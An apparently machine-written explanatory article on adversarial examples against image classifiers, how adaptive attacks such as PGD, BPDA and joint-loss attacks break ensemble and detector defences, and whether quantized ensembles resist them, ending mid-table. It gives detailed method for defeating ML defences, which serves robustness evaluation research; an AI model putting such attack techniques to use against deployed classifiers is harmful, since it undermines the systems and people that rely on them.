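# Adaptive attacks on ensemble defences, and whether ensembles of quantized models resist them

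## Adversarial examples, ensembles and quantized networks

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term for images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and most research since then has focused on images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the idea with a picture of a panda and an altered copy that looks the same to a human. A network labels the original correctly but mislabels the copy.

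An ensemble defence classifies each input with several models, in the hope that a perturbation that fools one will not fool the rest. Running several networks takes several times the computing resources of running one, so some designers use quantized networks, which store or compute their numbers with few bits. Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020) proposed such an ensemble in *EMPIR* and argued that low-precision networks are also harder to fool. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, had already found that perturbations transfer poorly between networks of different precision, though they considered quantization alone a poor defence. The open question is how well such an ensemble resists an adaptive attack, which is designed around the defence by someone who knows how it works.

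### The perturbation budget

If a classifier c correctly labels an image x as y, an adversarial example is an image x + δ for which c(x + δ) ≠ y and the size of δ is at most ε. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how size is measured. Most work on images uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so it lets an attacker make large changes to a few pixels.

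Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set fixed budgets for *RobustBench*, their public leaderboard of defended models. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031 on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets an attacker change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the budget is 4/255. Researchers allow far more on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are almost purely black and white. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used 0.3 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and pointed out that a budget above 0.5 is meaningless, since an attacker could then turn every picture into the same uniform grey.

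Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why small perturbations can fool a neural network. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If each of the n input values shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The effect grows with n, while the perturbation's max norm stays at ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at ε = 8/255 the output rises by about 96 times m. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen to them.

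### How attacks find a perturbation

The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from the original image, or from a random point within the budget, and repeats the update

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big).$$

Here L is the loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label y. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas the attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. The "descent" in the attack's name refers to descent on the negative of the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same step α. Proj then moves any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the edge of the allowed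 range.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) works fast against an undefended network. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked a standard ImageNet classifier with a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255, and the median image needed three steps. Attacking a defended model can take thousands of steps per image. PGD fails on many images, often because it cycles through the same points at the edge of the budget. A cycle proves that this run of PGD will fail, but the image may still have an adversarial example.

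Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that it was designed for speed rather than to find the best possible perturbation. The basic iterative method takes many smaller steps and clips the result to the budget after each one, which makes it PGD without the random start. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, trading off its size against a term that measures how far the model is from a mistake.

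Attacks also supply training material. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and fits the model to them. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the weights θ on the examples it produces. A weak inner attack leaves the network vulnerable to stronger ones. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on fast gradient sign examples with a large budget, the networks adapted to those examples and were not robust against PGD.

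### What the attacker has, and what robust accuracy measures

PGD needs the gradient, which a white-box attacker can compute directly from the model's architecture and weights. A query-based attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. If the outputs include a score for each class, the attacker can estimate the gradient by querying the model once with a pixel value raised by a small amount h and once with it lowered by h, then dividing the difference between the two scores by 2h. If the model returns only a label, the attacker has to search for the boundary between two classes by trial. White-box attackers sometimes fall back on these query-based methods, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) recommends them where a loss is hard to differentiate.

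A transfer attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses it against another. Szegedy and colleagues found early on that this can work even between networks with different numbers of layers or with no training images in common. But the error rate ranged from 2% to 87% when examples made for one of the six MNIST models they compared were tested on another.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The true robust accuracy is the share that stays correct under every allowed perturbation, but computing it exactly is intractable. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. An adversarial example proves that the model fails on that input, but a better attack may find examples that a weaker one missed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value,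 and stronger attacks lower it.

One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues makes the point, at ε = 8/255:

| Attack | Source of the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | An independently trained copy | 64.2% |
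| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained on unperturbed images only | 86.0% |

Someone who ran only the last attack would have concluded that the network was nearly invulnerable. The 45.8% is also a bound. Mądry and colleagues thought other gradient attacks were unlikely to do much better than PGD, because PGD runs from 100,000 random starting points around the same image ended at very similar losses. Other kinds of attack sometimes do much better. For one MNIST model, *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports a gap of over 22% between the ℓ2 robust accuracy under PGD and the lower accuracy under its own attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore advises evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and to give the attack full access to it.

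### Ensembles

An ensemble usually combines the predictions of its models, called members, in one of two ways. It can average the members' probabilities for each class and pick the class with the highest mean (averaged probabilities), or it can count each member's top class as one vote and pick the class with the most votes (majority vote).

Majority voting and averaging can give different predictions. Suppose three members choose between cat and dog, and their probabilities for cat are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10. Voting picks cat two to one, but averaging picks dog because the mean probability for cat is only 0.40. An attacker can therefore change the averaged prediction by badly fooling one member, whereas the vote is wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong. Sen and colleagues found that averaging was more accurate under attack with two members, and voting was more accurate with more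 than two.

Ensembles improve ordinary accuracy because different models tend to make different mistakes, and the case for using them as a defence extends this reasoning. If an attack fools each of three members 30% of the time, independently, and there are again two classes, the majority vote fails 21.6% of the time, which is a modest gain. But voting makes the defence worse when the members are weak. If the attack fools each member 80% of the time, the vote fails 89.6% of the time. Both figures assume that the members fail independently, which they do not if perturbations transfer between them.

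In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an ensemble of twelve MNIST networks that differed only in their random seeds. At ε = 0.25, the ensemble's error rate was 91.1% on examples aimed at the entire ensemble and 87.9% on examples aimed at one member. A single network of this type had an error rate of 89.4% under attack, so the eleven extra networks added almost no protection. Changing the random seed makes networks only slightly different, however, and later designers looked for other ways to make the members less alike. One option is to vary their numerical precision.

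### Quantization

Networks normally use 32-bit floating-point numbers, known as full precision. Quantization replaces these with numbers of fewer bits. Both Sen and colleagues and Bernhard and colleagues use the scheme of Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *DoReFa-Net*, which rounds a number x between 0 and 1 to k bits:

$$\mathrm{quantize}_k(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^k - 1)\,x\big)}{2^k - 1}.$$

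With two bits, 2^k − 1 is 3, so the only possible results are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Multiplying an x of 0.4 by 3 gives 1.2, which rounds to 1, and dividing by 3 gives 1/3. An x of 0.49 also gives 1/3, but 0.51 gives 2/3. Four bits give 16 levels, and eight bits give 256, as many as an ordinary image file has for each colour.

One can quantize a network's weights, its activations or both. Weights are the parameters learned in training, and they stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the intermediate values passed from layer to layer, and they change with the input. Zhou and colleagues apply the formula directly to activations, after an earlier step has confined them to the range from 0 to 1. Because weights can be negative, they first map the weights into that range, then rescale the quantized values to run from −1 to 1, so a 2-bit weight can be −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1.

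Rounding a network's activations hinders an attacker more than rounding its weights. With rounded weights, the network is somewhat different, but its output still changes gradually as the pixels change. Rounding the activations inserts a step function between the pixels and the output. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so PGD gets no direction to follow. Attackers usually get around this with the straight-through estimator, which computes a substitute gradient as if the rounding were the identity function. Researchers use the term gradient masking when a defence appears robust only because its gradients are useless. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers with zero gradients from their leaderboard because standard attacks cannot reliably measure their robustness.

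The timing of the rounding also matters. Quantization after training rounds the weights of a finished network, usually to 8 bits in the tools that Bernhard and colleagues list for phones and microcontrollers. Very low precision generally requires quantization during training. The network computes its predictions with rounded weights, but each update goes to a full-precision copy, so that training settles on weights that still work after rounding. The loss of accuracy depends a good deal on the network. On photographs of house numbers, one of the networks of Zhou and colleagues reached 97.5% accuracy with 1-bit weights and 2-bit activations, the same as at 32 bits, while another fell from 95.0% to 87.8%.

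People accept that loss because small devices have little memory. Bernhard and colleagues give the example of a common microcontroller with at most 384 kilobytes of working memory and 2 megabytes of flash storage. That flash storage can hold half a million 32-bit weights or four million 4-bit weights. Using fewer bits also saves energy by reducing memory traffic, and it speeds up arithmetic on suitable hardware.

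Quantization also reduces the storage and running time of ensembles. Sen and colleagues count each k-bit member as taking k/32 of the storage of a full-precision network, so adding two 4-bit members to one full-precision member increases total storage by only a quarter. They also built an MNIST ensemble consisting only of three low-precision networks. It needed 0.38 times the running time and 0.25 times the storage of a single full-precision network, whereas three full-precision networks need three times as much of both. The reduction in running time, unlike the reduction in storage, depends on a chip that runs low-precision operations faster than 32-bit ones.

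## What makes an attack adaptive, and how one is built against an ensemble

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call an attack adaptive if the attacker builds it after the defence is completely specified, uses knowledge of how the defence works, and is restricted only by the threat model. The threat model sets out what the attacker knows and may do, including the perturbation budget and whether the attacker has the architecture and weights. If the defence makes random choices, the threat model also specifies whether the attacker sees those choices or knows only their distribution. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on computing time, so a defence that takes ten times as long to attack as an equally robust one is no safer.

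When a defender changes a defence in response to an attack, the new version needs its own adaptive attack. Because one working attack is enough to break a defence, the defender has to show that none exists. Attackers have usually succeeded. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients an attacker could not use directly. They broke six of these completely and one partially. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen newer defences, almost all of which had already been tested by their designers with adaptive attacks. All thirteen lost much of their reported accuracy to techniques that were already well known. In their own tests, the designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

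### White-box attacks, transfer attacks and fixed suites

An attack can be white-box without being adaptive, if the attacker runs a standard method with its default settings. For example, the k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can change which activations are kept and make the loss jump. Its designers reported that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 version had 50.0% accuracy under white-box attacks of 20 to 40 steps at ε = 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around ordinary images and found a series of small plateaus, where the gradient at a single point gives little information about the wider slope. They therefore averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step, which reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

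The designers had also tried a transfer attack from an independently trained copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues consider this weak evidence because even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they cannot disprove a claim of robust accuracy below roughly 50%. Transfer attacks work better when the attacker can turn the defended model into a nearly identical one with useful gradients.

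A fixed attack suite runs the same attacks with the same settings on every model. This makes results comparable, but a trivial change to a model can defeat the suite's gradient attacks. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an undefended network that is changed only by rounding its final class scores very finely. The rounding defeats ordinary gradient attacks, even though the network is as easy to fool as before. An adaptive attacker would remove the rounding or estimate the gradient from the scores at nearby inputs.

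### Choosing what to attack

Tramèr and colleagues begin by reading the defence's paper and source code for reasons the original evaluation might have failed. They then write a loss, choose a method for maximising it, and revise both based on the results. They keep their attacks as close as possible to plain gradient descent, since a simple attack is easier to diagnose when it fails.

Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the whole defence wherever an attacker can differentiate it. One of the thirteen defences they studied compresses and reconstructs each image before classifying it, to remove perturbations that change only a few pixels. Its designers had tested it only on adversarial examples made for the classifier alone. Tramèr and colleagues wrote the compression as a differentiable function and attacked it together with the classifier. The median attack then changed 14.8 pixels,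 about the same as for an undefended network.

To attack a whole ensemble, the attacker computes one perturbation against all the members at once, which is called a joint attack. If some members round their activations, the attacker also needs a substitute for the missing gradients. Athalye and colleagues provide a general method for this, called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker computes the model's output exactly, including any rounding, and replaces the non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. The straight-through estimator is the special case that uses the identity function as the approximation. In their experiments, using the approximation to compute the output too was much less effective, and in one case it didn't work at all.

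Sometimes it is easier to attack only part of a defence. Another of the thirteen cases combined three networks and computed four scores for each class. When Tramèr and colleagues compared the four scores, only one varied much between classes. Attacking that score alone brought accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Similarly, in an ensemble of three that takes a majority vote, an attacker can find the two members that are easiest to fool together and ignore the third.

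### Consistent losses

An attack loss is consistent if higher values always mean the attack is closer to success. With an inconsistent loss, a perfect optimizer can reach the maximum and still fail to fool the model. This is a different problem from a masked gradient, which makes a loss hard to maximize.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence that trains one detector per class to score how strongly an image resembles that class. One version, called a generative classifier, predicts the class with the highest score and rejects the image if that score is low. Its designers had tested it with an attack that maximises the highest score among the wrong classes. But this attack can raise the true class's score by the same amount, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a target class and maximised its lead over the highest-scoring other class. Once the target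 was ahead, they raised its score further so that the defence would not reject the image. Their attack reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

Another version used an ordinary classifier for the prediction and consulted only the detector for the predicted class. The designers' loss also included the other detectors, so part of the perturbation budget went to changes that had no effect on the outcome. Correcting the loss lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

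### Objectives for a joint attack

An attacker can choose among several losses against an ensemble, because the members' outputs can be combined at different stages. Each member m computes a raw score, called a logit, for every class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Let p_m be the probability that member m gives to the true class, and M the number of members.

The mean-probability loss is the usual cross-entropy loss applied to the average:

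$$L_{\mathrm{prob}} = -\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\Big).$$

A loss that depends only on the true class's average probability suits an ensemble that averages probabilities, but with more than two classes it is only a rough guide to whether the prediction is wrong, even there. With ten classes, if the true class averages 0.30 and the other nine share the rest equally, the prediction is correct. If the true class averages 0.45 and another class averages 0.50, the prediction is wrong, yet the loss is lower. A margin loss avoids this problem by subtracting the true class's average from the highest average among the other classes. The result is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong.

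The mean-logit loss averages the members' logits before applying softmax, so if the members produce logits on different scales, one with large logits can dominate the average. For example, multiplying all of one network's logits by ten leaves its predicted class unchanged but gives it ten times as much influence on the average.

A third option is to sum the members' separate losses, −log p_m. Each loss can grow without limit, so the attack can keep raising the total by making an already fooled member more confident in its mistake.

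The three losses also push on the members differently. With two classes, let s_m be the true class's lead in member m's logits. The slope of each loss is then a weighted sum of the slopes of the s_m:

| Loss | Weight on member m, up to a common factor |
|---|---|
| Mean probability | p_m(1 − p_m) |
| Mean logit | The same for every member |
| Sum of member losses | 1 − p_m |

Suppose three members assign probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.05 to the true class. Summing their losses gives each of the two undecided members a weight of 0.49 and the member that is already wrong a weight of 0.95. The mean-probability loss instead gives each undecided member about five times as much weight as the wrong one. Each member's actual influence on the attack also depends on how steeply its score changes with the image.

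### Why averages do not match a majority vote

None of these three losses is consistent with a majority vote. The table below compares two images given to an ensemble with three members and two classes.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' probabilities for the true class | 0.51, 0.51, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.99 |
| Majority vote | Correct | Wrong |
| Mean probability of the true class | 0.36 | 0.63 |
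| Mean logit lead of the true class | −0.95 | 1.40 |
| Sum of member losses | 4.34 | 1.61 |
| Median probability of the true class | 0.51 | 0.45 |

The attack succeeds on image A and fails on image B when judged by the mean probability, but the vote gives the opposite result for both. The mean logit and the sum of losses are wrong in the same way. An attacker who used any of these three measures to choose between the images would keep the one that fails and discard the one that works.

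The median row suggests a better objective. For a chosen wrong class t, let each member's margin be its logit for t minus its highest logit for any other class. The margin is positive when the member votes for t, so with an odd number of members, the median margin is positive exactly when a majority votes for t. However, the gradient of the median comes from only one member at a time, and it can jump when a different member becomes the median.

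The attacker can smooth this out by choosing just enough members to form a majority and adding up their margins, with each margin capped at a small positive value κ. The cap stops the attack from using its budget on a member that has already changed its vote. An ensemble of three has only three possible pairs, so an attacker can try them all. With more members and many classes, t may win with less than a majority if the remaining votes are split, so this objective can be stricter than necessary.

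An inconsistent loss can still find adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues knowingly used the mean-probability loss against the majority vote in EMPIR, and the attack succeeded. It may have worked because that loss concentrates on undecided members, as the weights above show. The attack should check the actual vote after every step and keep any image that changes it, because the loss is not a reliable measure of success or failure.

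### Why disagreement between members is not enough

Designers of ensembles often try to make the members' gradients point in different directions, so that a perturbation aimed at one member has little effect on the others. A simplified calculation, an illustration and not a published result, shows how much this hinders an attacker who targets all the members at once.

Suppose there are two classes and M members, and each member's score for the true class changes linearly with the image. All the members start with the same margin. Let g_m be the direction that lowers member m's score fastest, scaled to length 1, and let c be the cosine of the angle between any two of these directions. A cosine of 1 means that they are identical, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The mean direction ḡ has squared length

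$$\|\bar g\|^2 = \frac{M + M(M-1)c}{M^2} = \frac{1+(M-1)c}{M}.$$

The product of ḡ with any single g_m is this same number. A step of ℓ2 length ε along ḡ therefore lowers every member's score by

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{g_m\cdot\bar g}{\|\bar g\|} = \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)c}{M}}.$$

No other step of the same length lowers all the scores by more, because the smallest reduction cannot exceed the average, and the average is largest along ḡ.

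If the gradients are at right angles, a perturbation aimed at one member has no effect on the others. A joint perturbation still fools all M members and has to be only √M times as long as one aimed at a single member, or 1.73 times for three members. To first order, the joint step fails only when the gradients cancel out, at c = −1/(M − 1), which is the lowest cosine that all pairs of M directions can share. It is −1 for two members, meaning exactly opposite gradients, −0.5 for three and about −0.11 for ten.

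A majority vote is easier to attack, because the attacker can ignore some of the members:

| Cosine between gradients | Extra length needed to fool all three members | Extra length needed to fool two of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ×1.00 | ×1.00 |
| 0.5 | ×1.22 | ×1.15 |
| 0 | ×1.73 | ×1.41 |
| −0.25 | ×2.45 | ×1.63 |
| −0.5 | Impossible | ×2.00 |

Even when the members disagree as much as possible, a perturbation twice the usual length fools two of the three. The standard budget often allows a perturbation that large when the networks have no adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced one such network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1% with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015, about half the standard 0.031. That network encoded its pixels in discrete levels as a defence, but they found it no more robust than a standard network.

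The calculation leaves out several properties of real ensembles. Their networks are not linear, so the gradients change along the way, and a later step may succeed where the first one was blocked. Directions that agree at the original image could also diverge further out. The members have unequal margins too, and with ten classes the attacker can pick the wrong class on which they agree most.

The choice of norm also matters, because an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel by the full ε. If each member depended on a different set of pixels, their gradients would be at right angles, but the attacker could fool all of them at once without needing a larger ε. Low transfer between members is therefore poor evidence that an ensemble will resist a joint attack.

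### Running the attack

After choosing an objective, the attacker still has to search thoroughly. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. Tramèr and colleagues often run a targeted attack for each wrong class and keep the best result, which they call a multi-targeted attack. On CIFAR-10 this takes nine runs per image. Targeting is especially useful against an ensemble that votes, because without a common target an attack might push three of five members towards three different wrong classes, and the true class would still win with two votes.

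Restarts repeat the attack from different random points within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues report that they can often lower accuracy by ten percentage points or more. Restarts also help show when further effort will barely improve an attack. After the initial attack on the class detectors, doubling the number of steps to 200 and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. Given this result and the simplicity of the defence, they thought a much stronger attack was unlikely.

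An evaluation that uses several attacks should combine their results image by image, counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting this worst case. Suppose one attack fools the model on images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another fools it on images 41 to 90. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but only ten images are classified correctly under both, so the measured robust accuracy is 10%. For an ensemble, the attacks have to be tested against the complete defence, because a single perturbation has to change the combined prediction. Counting images where different perturbations fool different members would exaggerate the attack's success.

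Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs that an attack is failing because of its gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients does better than a white-box attack.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate, or accuracy stays above zero with no limit on the perturbation at all.

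Defences that make random choices need one more step, expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many random draws.

### AutoAttack

Designers who choose step sizes, losses and restarts by hand can make mistakes, and they have little incentive to look for an attack that breaks their own defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to remove these choices. Their suite, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. The "ensemble" in the title is the set of attacks, not a set of models in the defence.

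Two of the attacks use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each reduction it returns to the best point found so far. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the models.

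One APGD attack uses cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when a model is very confident. Take three classes with logits of 4, 3 and 1, where the first class is correct. Multiplying them all by 1,000 changes no prediction, but the probability of the true class becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The other APGD attack therefore uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

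$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{b-a}{h_1-h_3}.$$

In this formula, a is the logit of the true class, b is the highest logit among the other classes, and h₁ and h₃ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. In the example, the loss is (3 − 4)/(4 − 1), or −1/3, both before and after the multiplication. The loss is positive only when the prediction is wrong. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

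The third attack, FAB, is a white-box method that AutoAttack also runs against nine target classes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

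To run AutoAttack on an ensemble, an evaluator must choose which output the attacks receive. If the code returns only vote counts, the outputs are step functions and the two APGD attacks get no useful gradient. If it returns averaged logits, the attacks have gradients to follow, but the averaged logits may give a different decision from the vote. Square Attack can query the vote itself, but vote counts change so rarely that the queries may do little to guide it. An evaluator could therefore run the suite correctly and get high robust accuracy without learning much about the ensemble.

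### What attack suites can do in 2026

Recent work has made standard attack suites faster and more flexible. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) measured how the choice of loss and target affects attacks on networks that were already robust. For one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, untargeted APGD left 70.28% accuracy with cross-entropy and 68.23% with DLR. Targeting wrong classes one by one lowered this to 67.29%, but took 1,938 seconds instead of about 275. The best hybrid, which starts with cross-entropy and then switches to DLR, reached 67.44% in about 275 seconds. The choice of loss and target mattered more on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, where untargeted cross-entropy left 44.06% accuracy and the targeted attack left 38.81%.

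Other researchers have changed which attacks go into the suite. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaced AutoAttack's manual selection with an automatic one. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, select attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, so that one evaluation gives the robust accuracy at every perturbation budget. An algorithm repeatedly gives more computing time to whichever attack brings the largest improvement for the time it uses. They chose the combinations using 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others.

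At the standard ℓ2 budgets, their largest suite matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models and left robust accuracy 1.5 percentage points lower on average than AutoAttack did. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five, and AutoAttack was ahead by an average of 0.2 points. The small gap suggests that combining standard ℓ∞ attacks adds little against adversarially trained networks, which make up most of the models tested. A different kind of attack might still do better than both.

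That agreement does not extend to defences with unusual components. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their suite, which contains only white-box gradient attacks, does not faithfully evaluate defences that have non-differentiable parts or hide their gradients. A quantized ensemble with a majority vote has two non-differentiable parts, the rounding and the vote. According to the copy of AutoAttack's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, its developers added automatic checks in September 2021 for cases where the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient. In the copy of the code on Hugging Face, these include checks of whether the model behaves randomly and what range its outputs cover. The checks warn the evaluator of a possible problem but do not supply a better attack.

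Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Researchers have since automated part of the work by searching through combinations of known losses, attack algorithms and substitute gradients. The search can find only attacks built from these components, so someone still has to notice that the ensemble takes a vote and supply a suitable loss. A standard attack such as APGD can then maximise the capped margins as readily as cross-entropy, using the straight-through estimator to obtain gradients for the quantized members.

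## Ensemble defences that adaptive attacks have broken

The best-known ensemble defences run all their members at full precision, and attackers have broken most of those that researchers re-examined. These cases show how much protection comes from combining models without quantizing them. They also show how designers can overestimate an ensemble's robust accuracy even after testing it against many attacks.

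### Combinations of weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They attacked three combinations, all of which can reject a suspicious image instead of classifying it, so an attack must cause a wrong label and avoid rejection. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack, so they measured each defence by the average ℓ2 length of the successful perturbations rather than by accuracy under a fixed limit on perturbation size. They drew 100 random test images from each dataset and discarded any the classifier already misclassified.

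Feature squeezing, a defence by Xu, Evans and Qi, runs one classifier on three versions of each image: the original, a copy with fewer colour levels, and a smoothed copy in which each pixel takes the median value of its neighbourhood. Reducing the colour levels should remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should remove large changes to a few. The system compares the class probabilities for the three versions and rejects the image if any two sets differ too much. Its designers reported that it separated adversarial from ordinary images with 99.74% accuracy, but they had made the adversarial images with standard attacks that took no account of the squeezing.

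Reducing the colour levels is a form of quantization, but it rounds the image and leaves the network alone. It removes the gradient just as rounded activations do. He and colleagues avoided this problem by running the optimizer on the network without the rounding step. After each update they rounded the image and checked whether the network misclassified it, and they repeated the search from several random starting points. On MNIST, the average length hardly changed until very few levels remained:

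| Bits per pixel value | Images successfully attacked | Average ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (no reduction) | 100% | 1.38 |
| 4 | 100% | 1.39 |
| 3 | 100% | 1.43 |
| 2 | 99% | 1.69 |
| 1 | 100% | 3.86 |

On CIFAR-10, reducing the colour depth to 3 bits raised the average perturbation length from 0.214 to 0.945, but He and colleagues judged the changes imperceptible. For comparison, changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74.

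Rounding the image gives limited protection because it erases small changes that stay between rounding thresholds but magnifies those that cross one. With 3 bits, neighbouring levels are 1/7 apart, so a tiny increase can make a value just below a threshold jump by 0.143. If pixel values were spread evenly, about 44% would lie within 8/255 of a threshold. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 could shift each of these in one direction by more than four times that budget.

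The median filter gave no protection. On CIFAR-10, the average length was 0.205 with the filter and 0.214 without it. On MNIST, a large 5 × 5 pixel filter made the attack easier and cut the average length to 0.61.

He and colleagues attacked the complete system by following the gradients for the original and smoothed versions of the image together. They used the colour-reduced version only to check whether the system would reject the image. The attack succeeded on every image. On MNIST the average perturbation length was 4.76, 23% more than for 1-bit colour alone. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.601, less than the 0.945 for 3-bit colour alone. An image that passes the complete system will usually also fool the classifier after colour reduction, so the search against colour reduction alone had probably missed some smaller perturbations.

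Abbasi and Gagné (2017) combined a general classifier with specialists that each cover only some of the classes. For each class, one specialist covers the classes that attacks most often confuse with it, and another covers the rest. With ten classes, this makes 21 classifiers, and 11 of them can vote for any given class. The ensemble is fully confident only when all 11 agree. Abbasi and Gagné found that confidence dropped on adversarial examples from standard attacks, so the ensemble could reject them.

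He et al. picked a random target class for each image and added up the losses of the eleven classifiers that could vote for it. On MNIST, every attack produced a unanimous vote for the wrong class. The average perturbation length was 2.50, 81% more than for a single classifier. Part of the increase probably comes from the random targets, because the attack on the single classifier could succeed with any wrong class. Under the linear calculation in the previous section, eleven members with equal margins and gradients at right angles would have required 3.3 times the single-classifier length. The members' weaknesses seem to have overlapped substantially, even though the designers had given them different classes to learn.

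The last combination joined three detectors that different teams had designed. Gong and colleagues trained a second network to recognise adversarial images, Metzen and colleagues trained one on the classifier's inner layers, and Feinman and colleagues measured how unusual the values in the final hidden layer were. The combined system rejected an image if any of the three detectors flagged it.

He et al. turned this into an ordinary classification problem by adding an eleventh class for adversarial inputs. If D(x) is the highest of the three detector scores, with positive values meaning an alarm, the new class's logit is (D(x) + 1) times the classifier's highest logit. As long as that highest logit is positive, the new class wins exactly when a detector raises an alarm. The attacker then only has to aim for a wrong class among the original ten. On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation length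 rose from 0.11 with no defence to 0.18 with all three detectors, only slightly more than was needed against the strongest detector alone.

He and colleagues suspected that transfer was the reason, and measured how often a perturbation that evaded one detector also evaded the others:

| Detector under attack | Also evades Gong | Also evades Metzen | Also evades Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
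| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
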